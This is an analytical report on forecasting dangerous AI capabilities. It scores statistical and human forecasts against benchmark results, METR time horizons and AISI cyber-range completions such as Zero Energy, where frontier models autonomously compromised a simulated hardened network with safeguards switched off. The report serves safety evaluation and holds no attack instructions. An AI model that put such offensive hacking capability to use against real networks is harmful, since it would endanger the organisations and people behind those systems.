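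*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies reliability mathematics directly to language-model agents. It converts logs of an agent's steps into a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. When failures are rare, the chain's behaviour approaches the Goel-Okumoto model. But the chain describes steps within the runs of one agent, so it can't be used to forecast how a later model will perform.

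Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to compare 15 models released over 24 months. They found that reliability, which they defined as consistent, robust and predictable behaviour, had improved much less than accuracy. They did not fit a growth curve, and no published study appears to have fitted a reliability-growth model to a dangerous capability across AI generations.

### What evaluators can still use

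*Reliability Growth During a Development Testing Program* (Barlow and Scheuer, 1964), a RAND study for NASA's Apollo programme, assumes only that changes to a system do not make it worse. Barlow and Scheuer objected to imposing "an arbitrary growth pattern" on test results, so they did not use a growth curve. If a later stage appears worse than an earlier one, their method combines the results of the two. In their example, a system succeeded in 35 of 54 trials over nine stages. Ignoring growth gives a success rate of 65%, while their method estimates 79% for the final version.

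In a simplified form, the same method works for AI models. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 trials, and AISI's April figure for GPT-5.5 was 2 of 10. An analyst who assumes that the later model is no worse would estimate 25% for both. In the illustration with 0, 0, 3 and 6 successes, the scores never fall, so the estimates equal the observed rates. The forecast is that the fifth model will be at least as good as the fourth. This is more sensible than 38%, but it lacks the upper limit that a safety evaluator needs.

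Barlow and Scheuer also separated failures that redesign could correct from those it could not. Evaluators could similarly separate runs in which an agent lacked a skill from runs that ended in a refusal or a network fault. From the second group, they could estimate how far below 100% the success rate might stay however skilled the agent became.

Testing for a trend doesn't require a growth curve either. The military handbook recommends the Laplace test, which checks whether the times between failures are getting longer. For pass/fail trials, an analyst can add up the generation numbers of the successes. In the illustration, three successes in generation 3 and six in generation 4 give a total of 33. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the forty trials, a total of at least 33 would occur about once in 6,000 cases.

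That is strong evidence that the models' true success rates differ, but weaker evidence of a steady trend. If the models differed for reasons unrelated to their order, scores of 0, 0, 3 and 6 would appear in ascending order one time in twelve.

Reliability engineers have a separate method, called projection, for predicting the effect of particular repairs. They estimate how often each fault causes a failure and multiply that rate by 1 − d, where d is the share of those failures the repair is expected to prevent. Hall says 0.8 is a common average for d.

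Suppose five of ten runs fail at one difficult step, two of the other five fail later, and three succeed. The failure rates at the two points are 50% and 40%. If the next model fails 80% less often at the difficult step, its failure rate there will be 10%, and its overall success rate will be 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. Evaluators could use such calculations to show which single improvement would bring a model close to a threshold, but they would need to record where each run stopped. They would still have to guess which skills the next model will gain, because developers rarely know this in advance, whereas an engineer has a list of planned repairs.

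## How have published forecasts compared with later benchmark results?

Most forecasts published in 2025 underestimated AI progress, but some overestimated it. A February 2025 statistical forecast for the end of the year was 16 percentage points too low for hacking exercises and 6 points too high for software engineering. Dates based on METR's seven-month doubling time were 7 to 16 months too late. The ranges published with these estimates often excluded the actual results because they accounted for noise in past data but not for a change in the rate of progress.

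### From release date to benchmark score

Pimpale and colleagues forecast the scores of the best AI agents on three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems; Cybench, the set of hacking exercises; and RE-Bench, the test of AI research. They compared six methods. Two use a logistic curve to predict the benchmark score directly from release date or training compute. The other four use a straight line to predict a general measure of capability from release date or compute, then a logistic curve to predict the score from that measure.

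They tried two general measures. One is a weighted average of a model's scores on several benchmarks, with weights that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The other is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes.

With Elo as the measure, a forecast for release date t has two parts:

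R = c + dt

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bR))

R is the predicted rating and p is the predicted score. Substituting the first equation into the second makes p a logistic function of release date, with slope bd. Using ratings as an intermediate step helps because many models have them, so forecasters can estimate the pace of progress, d, from far more models than have been tested on the benchmark. For SWE-bench, Pimpale and colleagues ran only 17 models themselves.

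Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods with 38 existing models on six benchmarks that did not involve agents. The typical error for Elo was 8 points, excluding the error in predicting future ratings. Predicting Elo from release date, and then benchmark score from Elo, was competitive with the other methods. They chose this approach because release dates and ratings are public for leading models.

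Apollo Research's summary of the work, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, gives forecasts for January 2026. Some assume a simple scaffold, and others assume the best agents anyone has built. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best scores achieved by the end of 2025. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the starting code and a score of 1 matches human experts.

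| Benchmark | Forecast, simple scaffold | Forecast, best agents | Best score by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.13 |

The forecast for the best agents was 6 points too high on SWE-bench and 16 points too low on Cybench. Assuming no change from the records at the start of 2025 would have produced errors of 9 points on SWE-bench and 47 on Cybench, so the forecast improved on that assumption much more on Cybench, where scores rose quickly.

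At the end of 2025, the best agents' scores were about three months behind the forecast on SWE-bench and about six months ahead on Cybench. These estimates come from drawing a straight line in log-odds between the January forecasts and the dates by which Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90%, which were March 2026 for SWE-bench and December 2026 for Cybench.

The simple-scaffold forecast for SWE-bench is harder to score because the record of 80.9% may partly reflect a better scaffold. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best scaffolds raised SWE-bench success rates by almost 40% in late 2024, but the gap later showed signs of closing. The forecasts for simple and better scaffolds were still 33 points apart for January 2026. If simple agents had nearly caught up by then, the simple-scaffold forecast of 54% was much too low.

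The RE-Bench comparison is also imperfect because the forecast was for agents with little tuning, while the score of 1.13 comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Even so, an error of 0.4 is large on a scale where human experts score 1.

### Did the date intervals hold?

Pimpale and colleagues gave 95% intervals for when agents would reach high scores. Their interval for reaching 90% on SWE-bench ran from October 2025 to September 2027. The record was still below 90% at the end of 2025, which is consistent with the interval but barely tests it.

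The Cybench interval, from April 2026 to April 2029, almost certainly began too late. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and *Cybench*, a web page of notes on Anthropic's results, lists a 100% success rate for that model, with 30 trials on each exercise. Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 exercises because of infrastructure constraints. Opus 4.6 would have scored 87.5% on the full set if it had failed the other five, and 90% if it had solved one of them. That puts the crossing about ten months before the central estimate and two months before the interval began.

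In the same notes, Opus 4.5, the leading Claude model at the end of 2025, has a score of 89% on the 35 exercises. If that figure is used instead of Epoch AI's 82%, the January forecast was 23 points too low.

Gemini 3 Pro passed the human-expert score on RE-Bench in November 2025, within the forecast interval and 13 months before the central estimate. The interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, and a range of nearly eight years gives an evaluator little help in planning. Although the model passed the expert score, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) places its overall RE-Bench result "substantially below" the safety threshold at which Google would raise an alert.

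Pimpale and colleagues had warned that almost all their data came from models that improved mainly through larger initial training runs. Newer models also learned to reason at length and received more training on agent tasks, so some of the team thought the forecasts were too low. That explanation fits Cybench and RE-Bench but not SWE-bench, where a limit on achievable scores may have mattered more. When Epoch AI ran many models on SWE-bench, they collectively solved only 87% of the problems. To reach the forecast of 87%, a single agent would therefore have had to solve as many problems as all those models combined.

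### Human forecasters

Human forecasters made much the same errors as the statistical method. In a survey by the AI Digest, an online publication about AI, 421 people forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Most came through its newsletter and posts on X, and 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI. Two benchmarks in the table have a second starting score because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, around the time the survey opened. OSWorld tests simple computer use.

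| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% with o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% with o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

The survey medians for SWE-bench and Cybench were within 4 points of the statistical forecasts and erred in the same directions. Such agreement is weak evidence that either forecast is right, because the same past scores informed both. On RE-Bench, the survey respondents did far better, although they were forecasting the best score from any agent.

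The 80% intervals contained the result 81% of the time on average, but this is limited evidence of good calibration because there were only five outcomes. All 130 valid intervals for Cybench, for example, were checked against the same score, so the survey's nearly 700 intervals provide far fewer than 700 independent tests. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after writing its analysis, and the coverage figure may still refer to the older score.

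Among the forecasters who explained their Cybench answers, several expected the exercises to stay hard and did not extrapolate the existing trend. Many also thought that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores, which is a mistake about disclosure rather than capability. Forecasts of dangerous capabilities are especially prone to this mistake because they are usually scored against what a developer or an institute chooses to report.

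Some respondents expected SWE-bench scores to climb quickly because the record was already on the steep part of an S-curve. The scenario *AI 2027* overestimated progress by more. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, so the actual gain was about a fifth of the predicted one.

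Earlier forecasts were instead too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023 with AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records on other questions. Both groups underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and the results fell in the far upper tail of their forecast distributions. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind were the furthest off, while Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated.

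Assuming faster progress would have improved the MATH and Cybench forecasts but made the SWE-bench forecasts worse, so no single correction would have fixed them all.

### Forecasts of risk levels

The AI Digest survey also asked directly about dangerous capabilities. Under its 2023 safety framework, OpenAI rated its models' risk in several areas as low, medium, high or critical, and respondents gave the probability that each rating would rise during 2025. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so the question about it has no result.

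The Brier score for these three questions, where 0 would be perfect, is:

(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 = 0.26

Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters, but their largest error was on weapons, the area with the most serious consequences. Many respondents doubted that models could devise truly new threats, and Epoch AI's analysis suggests they were right. But a model could also receive the high rating by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, and respondents underestimated how likely that was.

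Phuong and colleagues' 2024 paper on dangerous-capability tests also includes dates predicted by professional forecasters. Scoring those predictions fairly requires running the same tests on later models under comparable conditions. A change in the risk rating a company gives its model is not enough.

### METR's seven-month doubling time

Growth rates can also be scored by extending them from a known starting point. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizon and estimated that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives their original doubling time as 212 days. A revised version of the Kwa and West paper, which added o3, gives 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

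Kwa and colleagues also warned that the pace might have changed. The horizon of o3 was significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006), and models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. The researchers had little confidence in the recent trend because it was based on so few models.

The table extends both rates from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had a 50% horizon of one hour in February 2025. The measured values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The figure for Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary account. The last column shows how much later models would have reached each measured horizon if horizons had doubled every 212 days.

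| Model and release | Forecast, 212 days | Forecast, 143 days | Measured horizon (95% interval) | Delay in the 212-day forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.7 h | 2.2 h | 3.6 h (2.0 to 8.0) | 7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 h | 3.8 h | 5.3 h (2.8 to 12.2) | 8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.1 h | 5.4 h | 12 h (5.3 to 66) | 14 months |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3.8 h | 7.2 h | at least 16 h (8.5 to 55) | at least 14 months |

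The 212-day forecast is below the measurement interval for all four models. The 143-day forecast is also too low for all four, but it is within the interval for the first three. These intervals describe uncertainty in the measurements, not in the forecasts. Even with a doubling time of 166 days, the fast end of the paper's interval, the long-run trend still gives forecasts that are too low, at 3.1 hours for Opus 4.5 and 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview.

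On METR's older suite, the same calculation gives 2.3 hours for Opus 4.5, which is within the measured interval of 1.8 to 21 hours. An analyst in December 2025 could therefore have kept the seven-month trend. Only the interval from the larger suite, released the next month, excluded the forecast.

Refitting the whole period would not have shown the change either. With models up to November 2025 included, the doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, well within the original interval. The change appeared only in the fit to models since 2023, which gave a doubling time of 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days that does not overlap the original one. A longer record makes the estimate of the average rate more precise, but it also reduces the influence of recent changes on that estimate.

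Later measurements continue the same pattern. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports on the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which found that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the horizon had doubled every 212 days, it would have been about 8 hours by then and would not have reached 40 hours until March 2028, 16 months later. METR had changed the tasks again, so this comparison is less exact than the others.

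Kwa and colleagues made a longer-range forecast that cannot be checked yet. They gave an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030 for reaching a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. They warned that the interval left out most of their uncertainty, which came from possible changes in the trend and doubts about whether the results apply to real work. If the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 167 hours in about July 2027, a year before the interval begins.

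Forecasts of the 80% horizon were more accurate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* used METR's figures to derive the rule that models will be able to do 80% of the time what they can now do half the time after two doublings, or 14 months. The rule predicted that the 80% horizon would reach one hour in late April 2026, but Opus 4.6 had already reached about 1 hour 10 minutes in February. The predicted date was therefore more than two months too late, compared with 14 months for the 50% forecast. The 80% forecast was closer because the ratio between the two horizons grew, from between four and six in the original paper to about ten for Opus 4.6. However, the 80% figure is sensitive to the choice of curve and could be twice as long.

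AI Futures Project also compared its *AI 2027* forecast with METR's 80% horizons. It reported that progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from its April 2025 model, but 0.66 times as fast as the curve it had published, which contained an error. Because the result depends on which curve is used, forecasters should specify in advance which one they want others to score.

### AISI's cyber time horizons

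AISI's estimates changed even faster than METR's. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of hacking exercises that models could complete was doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* described eight months as an upper bound, so AISI already thought progress might be faster. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months.

That revision came partly from measuring a different period. The November trend went back to early 2023, while the February estimate started with the first reasoning models in late 2024. AISI also kept the cap of 2.5 million tokens per trial and focused on 80% success, so the February trend describes reliable performance on a small token budget.

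Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends. AISI could not say whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It also could not measure the jump precisely, because only six exercises take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt with the cap, and also completed the sixth every time without it.

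A rough calculation shows how large the error may have been. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes when Anthropic released it in September 2025. AISI later estimated a horizon of roughly two hours for the most capable models it tested on the same budget. As an illustration, the calculation uses that figure for Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. The table shows when the horizon would have grown from 16 minutes to two hours under each doubling time.

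| Assumed doubling time | Horizon reaches two hours | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (November 2025 estimate) | September 2027 | 17 months late |
| 5.0 months (slowest after leaving out one model) | December 2026 | 8 months late |
| 4.7 months (February 2026 estimate) | November 2026 | 7 months late |
| 4.1 months (fastest after leaving out one model) | September 2026 | almost 6 months late |

The errors would be smaller if Sonnet 4.5 was below the trend when it came out, and larger if Mythos Preview's true horizon was longer than two hours.

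The leave-one-out range of 4.1 to 5.0 months shows that no single past model determines the slope. It does not indicate how far the next model might fall from the curve or whether the slope is about to change, so it should not serve as a forecast interval. AISI did not present it as one and described the fitted curve as "not a future prediction".

Past revisions would have given a more realistic idea of the uncertainty. AISI's estimate of the doubling time had just fallen by about 40% in three months. A forecaster in February who allowed for another fall of that size, to about 2.8 months, would have put the early end of the range for a two-hour horizon around the start of June 2026. That is still almost two months after Mythos Preview, but much closer than any date in the leave-one-out range.

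## Would these methods have anticipated the cyber-range completions of 2026?

Some of the methods would have put the chance of a first completion above 50%, but none would have predicted how consistently AI models would complete Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra completed that network in all 11 of its finished runs. Just before those runs, a Bayesian model with a wide prior would have put the chance of a perfect score at about 7%. Logistic and reliability-growth fits would not have helped before any of the three events. The most useful early signs came from other tests and from notes on where agents got stuck.

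### Three cut-off dates

The replay below is an illustration, calculated from records a forecaster inside AISI could have had at the time. It stops just before each of three first completions.

The first forecast date is 6 April 2026, the day before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By then, six models had failed all 40 of their combined full-budget runs on The Last Ones. Ten of those runs were by GPT-5.4, the latest of the six.

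The second stop is in early May, before the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint attempted Cooling Tower. The first checkpoint and GPT-5.5 had failed to complete it, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* noted that no model had completed the range. AISI did not state how many attempts the two models had, so the replay assumes ten each.

The third stop comes after GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy and before GPT-6 Astra's first run. This moment is partly hypothetical, because AISI tested all three OpenAI models in its first use of the range and may have run them in any order. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) and EconoTimes report that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but not how many it made. The replay assumes twelve, the number each Astra model started.

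At each stop, the forecaster predicts whether the next model will complete the range at least once and whether it will do so in at least half of its attempts. The first prediction is about whether the capability exists, and the second is closer to a threshold that a safety framework might use.

### What each method would have forecast

The simplest method applies the binomial result to the next model, assuming it will be no better than the last. Ten failures put the 95% upper limit on the true success rate at 26%, but this limit can't be scored directly because it isn't the probability of an outcome. With a uniform prior, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials after n straight failures is m/(n + m + 1). For ten failures and ten new trials, this is 10/21, or 48%.

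The Bayesian model starts from the same ten failures and the same prior, then adds a jump in log-odds for the new generation. The jump follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of either 1.5 or 3. The reliability-growth method is Crow's discrete power law. The last method extends the trend in average steps completed and converts the result into a completion rate, assuming that all steps are independent and equally hard.

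The replay uses the Brier score, as in the AI Digest survey. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. A forecast of 65% for something that happens scores (0.65 − 1)², or about 0.12. The replay treats a missing forecast as 50%, which always scores 0.25.

In the table, the first figure in each pair is the chance of at least one completion, and the second is the chance of completing at least half the attempts.

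| Method | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy | Brier score, any completion | Brier score, at least half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change since the last model | 48%, 1% | 48%, 1% | 46%, 0.3% | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Logistic fit | no forecast | no forecast | no forecast | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bayesian, jumps with s = 1.5 | 65%, 20% | 65%, 20% | 64%, 15% | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Bayesian, jumps with s = 3 | 60%, 30% | 60%, 30% | 59%, 26% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
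| Power law | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | no forecast | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Trend in average steps | 96%, 12% | no forecast | no forecast | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| **What happened** | 3 of 10: yes, no | 3 of 10: yes, no | 11 of 11: yes, yes | | |

Every record contains only failures, so the logistic fit's slope is undefined and it gives no forecast. The power law does worse on the first question. Its best-fitting exponent after 40 failures in 40 trials is exactly 1, which means no growth, so it forecasts a success rate of zero for every future model. The power law can't be fitted to Zero Energy because only one stage of testing is available.

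The power law's excellent score on the second question is misleading, because the method had no forecast for the one case where the answer was yes. It forecast 0% for the other two cases, where the answer was no. If the analyst had repeated the 0% forecast for Zero Energy, the score would have been 0.33, the same as for the no-change method.

The Bayesian model has the best score on the first question, but much of its forecast comes from the prior on the last model's success rate. Even without a jump, the uniform prior gives 48%, while the Jeffreys prior would give 29%. The forecasts for The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are identical because the Bayesian model's only data for each range is ten failures. An analyst who knew that the next agent on Cooling Tower was a later checkpoint of an existing model, not a new generation, might have chosen a smaller jump and scored worse.

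The trend in average steps gives the best single forecast, but for the wrong reasons. In AISI's comparison of seven models, the implied log-odds of success on each step rose by about 0.1 a month. Extending that trend for two months from Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps gives an average of about 18 steps and a completion rate of 28%, close to Mythos Preview's 3 completions in 10 attempts.

Two errors had cancelled out. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, so progress was about three times as large as the trend predicted. But the conversion from steps to completions overestimated the chance of completion. It put Opus 4.6's chance of at least one completion in ten runs at 92%, and Opus 4.6 had none. A careful analyst would have noticed that failure and lowered the forecast for the next model.

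The method could not have helped with the other two ranges. AISI's posts did not give average steps for Cooling Tower, and Zero Energy has no planned sequence of steps to count.

### Zero Energy

AISI built Zero Energy because its older ranges were becoming too easy. When AISI announced the first completion of The Last Ones in April, it warned that ranges without defences would soon fail to separate the most capable models or reveal trends. It planned new ranges that would simulate hardened networks.

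Zero Energy represents the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted route for the agent to find, so a model had to discover a weakness that the designers did not know about.

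That makes Zero Energy difficult in a different way from The Last Ones. According to Thesis9, AISI says it is significantly harder but can't precisely quantify the difference. A forecaster could not simply have placed Zero Energy on a scale of human working time, as METR does with its tasks.

The results were as clear as a dozen runs can be.

| Model | Completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
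|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated fault in the test infrastructure. The other 11 runs all succeeded, which puts the lower end of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for its success rate at about 71%. If AISI had counted the interrupted run as a failure, it would be about 62%. Either way, the model's true success rate on this network is almost certainly above 50%.

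The number of attempts GPT-5.6 Sol made is not given, but it matters little to the comparison with GPT-6 Astra. Even with only three attempts, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.003. With twelve, the 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate would have an upper end of about 26%, far below the lower end of GPT-6 Astra's interval. But GPT-5.6 Sol's failures apply only to the test conditions, and AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

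Both Astra models have a 100% success rate, but time and cost still distinguish them. The newer model's median run took about a third as long and cost about 40% as much, so these measures kept changing after the success rate could no longer rise.

Even AISI, which knew the range best, did not expect this result. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models beat the range the first time AISI tested them and that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". However, his remark came after the event and contains no date or probability that could be scored. Thesis9 adds that AISI repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during 2026.

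The forecasts in the replay were further off than their Brier scores suggest, because the threshold in the second question is only half the attempts. If GPT-6 Astra had been no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance of 11 completions in 11 runs would have been about one in 2.5 million. The Bayesian model assigns that result a 1% chance with the narrower prior on jumps and 7% with the wider one.

The range was easier than a real network. It had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search through. AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with hacking, so the results do not describe the public versions of the models.

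AISI also made a setup mistake that gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than intended, although they had no login credentials. AISI describes this as starting from assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold in the network. The success rates for attacks from outside the network could therefore be much lower. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

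The setup error probably does not explain the difference between the models, because if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, it still failed. But the error makes Zero Energy a poor test of forecasts about the network AISI meant to build, because no model has yet attempted that network.

### The same two models on Irregular's tests

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two generations, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on many more tasks and finds large but uneven gains. It uses three sets of tests. In the newest, FrontierCyber, a model must reach a stated objective on real, current software or hardware that contains no planted flaw. CyScenarioBench tests whole multi-stage operations, and the Atomic Challenges test single skills.

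| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% | – |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 1.4 |
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% | – |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% | – |
| Atomic: evading detection | 51% | 52% | about 0 |

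Across all 226 FrontierCyber challenges, the number solved rose from 34 (15%) to 86 (38%). This gain of about 1.2 in log-odds is close to the average jump of 1 in the replay's Bayesian prior, so the prior was reasonable for the typical task, but Zero Energy was far from typical.

Suppose a forecaster had known Irregular's overall gain, 1.2 in log-odds, but not the Zero Energy result. Twelve failures and a uniform prior give GPT-5.6 Sol an estimated success rate of 7% on the range. Adding the gain raises it to about 21%, or two or three expected completions in 11 runs.

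As with time horizons, results on single tasks can change much more than the average does, so a prior for one range needs a wider spread than the averages imply. Results for each FrontierCyber challenge would help a forecaster choose that spread.

Difficulty labels would not have been a reliable guide either. Irregular sorts challenges into four groups by predicted difficulty, but GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The labels did correctly identify a group that neither model could solve. Still, a forecaster who assumed that new models master easier tasks first would have predicted a different pattern.

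Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, while AISI described Zero Energy as hardened and reported that every attempt against it succeeded. These findings are compatible because the targets differ. FrontierCyber's targets are real products that their makers maintain, while Zero Energy is a network that one team built in five months, with an unintended advantage for the agent. "Hardened" covers a wide range of difficulty, so a forecast that a model will defeat "a hardened target" needs to name the target.

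The previous change of generation brought a much smaller improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found GPT-5.6 Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. Both models solved all 22 Atomic Challenges at least once, and their average scores on each kind of challenge differed by no more than two points. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 improved modestly over Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks. A forecast of the next jump based on these two steps would have been much too low.

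Combining Irregular's two reports into one series would add another error. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges (10%) in the earlier report and 15% in the later one, which used a different version of the benchmark. Comparing the older figure for GPT-5.6 Sol with the newer one for GPT-6 Astra would show a rise of 28 percentage points instead of 23. GPT-5.6 Sol's average on evading detection also changed between the reports, from 56% to 51%.

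### Which signs came early?

Before any model completed The Last Ones, scores on shorter hacking exercises were rising fast. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says no model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025. A year later, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 52% of attempts at AISI's advanced expert set, though it still failed all ten runs on the range. AISI's *Are AI evaluations keeping pace with agent performance on cyber tasks?* noted that success on Irregular's hard tasks had risen from near zero to roughly 60%, and warned that standard tests might understate what models could do.

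These scores were a good reason to expect a completion soon, but not enough to predict which model would achieve it. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview scored 69% on the expert exercises, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 49%. The uncertainties on such scores are 15 points or more, which is too large to rank the first two models or to set a cut-off above which models complete the range.

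Average steps on The Last Ones also rose early, but a stalled average is hard to interpret. AISI points out that an agent may stop because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't sustain a plan long enough. A forecaster would expect the first problem to end when a model learns that skill, and the second when models in general get better at long tasks.

The best clue that a model would complete Cooling Tower was that the agents had got stuck in the office network. AISI said at the time that Mythos Preview's failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Results on The Last Ones had just shown that models were quickly getting better at attacking office networks. A forecaster who knew only that the score was zero would have missed this clue. But GPT-5.5 had also completed The Last Ones and then failed Cooling Tower, so success on one range did not guarantee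 success on the other.

The signs before Zero Energy were stronger. By July 2026, the best models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones. In August, OpenAI said Astra's early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out a Critical rating for cybersecurity, one level above GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model can reach Critical by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal, which is close to what the Zero Energy test required.

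When Astra launched the next month, OpenAI reported that it scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's own tests therefore pointed to an unusually large jump well before AISI published its result. Only OpenAI's rating directly addressed end-to-end attacks, and its wording, "cannot rule out", is compatible with either a 10% or a 90% chance.

These signs are all easier to spot in hindsight. A fair assessment would list every warning of the same kind and count how many were not followed by a completion. For example, GPT-5.4's expert scores had reached 52% without a completion.

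### What three events can settle

Three events are enough to reject a method that assigns them zero probability. The power law gave The Last Ones a completion probability of zero, so the first success refuted it.

The three first completions are far too few to choose between the other methods. If the forecasts are treated as independent, the narrower Bayesian model gave all three a combined probability of 27%, and the no-change method gave them 10%. That ratio is only 2.6 to 1, so someone who began with a mild preference for the no-change method could reasonably keep it. Even if the true chance of a completion had been 50% each time, all three would have happened one time in eight.

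The choice of dates is a bigger problem. The replay stops just before three successes, so a forecaster who always predicted a completion with certainty would score perfectly on the first question. The answer to the second question was no twice, which reduces this bias but does not remove it.

A fairer replay also includes the models that failed. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, which succeeded, five models failed every full-budget run on The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 came after the first Mythos Preview checkpoint on Cooling Tower and also failed. The table adds these six failures to the three successes. Each forecast is based on the previous model's results.

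| Method | Brier score, three successes | Brier score, all nine cases |
|---|---|---|
| No change since the last model | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Bayesian, jumps with s = 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The ranking of the two methods reverses because the Bayesian model had given a completion a probability of at least 63% every time, and most of the time there was none. A fuller version would have accounted for the earlier failures and lowered its forecasts, including the one for Mythos Preview. Neither method does better than a constant forecast of 50%.

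Nine cases are few, and these are not independent. They come from one institute and three ranges, two of the three successes came from checkpoints of the same model, and several of the failures came from models released within weeks of each other. All the cautious methods would look bad together in a period of fast progress, as would all the bold ones in a slow period.

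## How should evaluators spend their trials and decide that a threshold is near?

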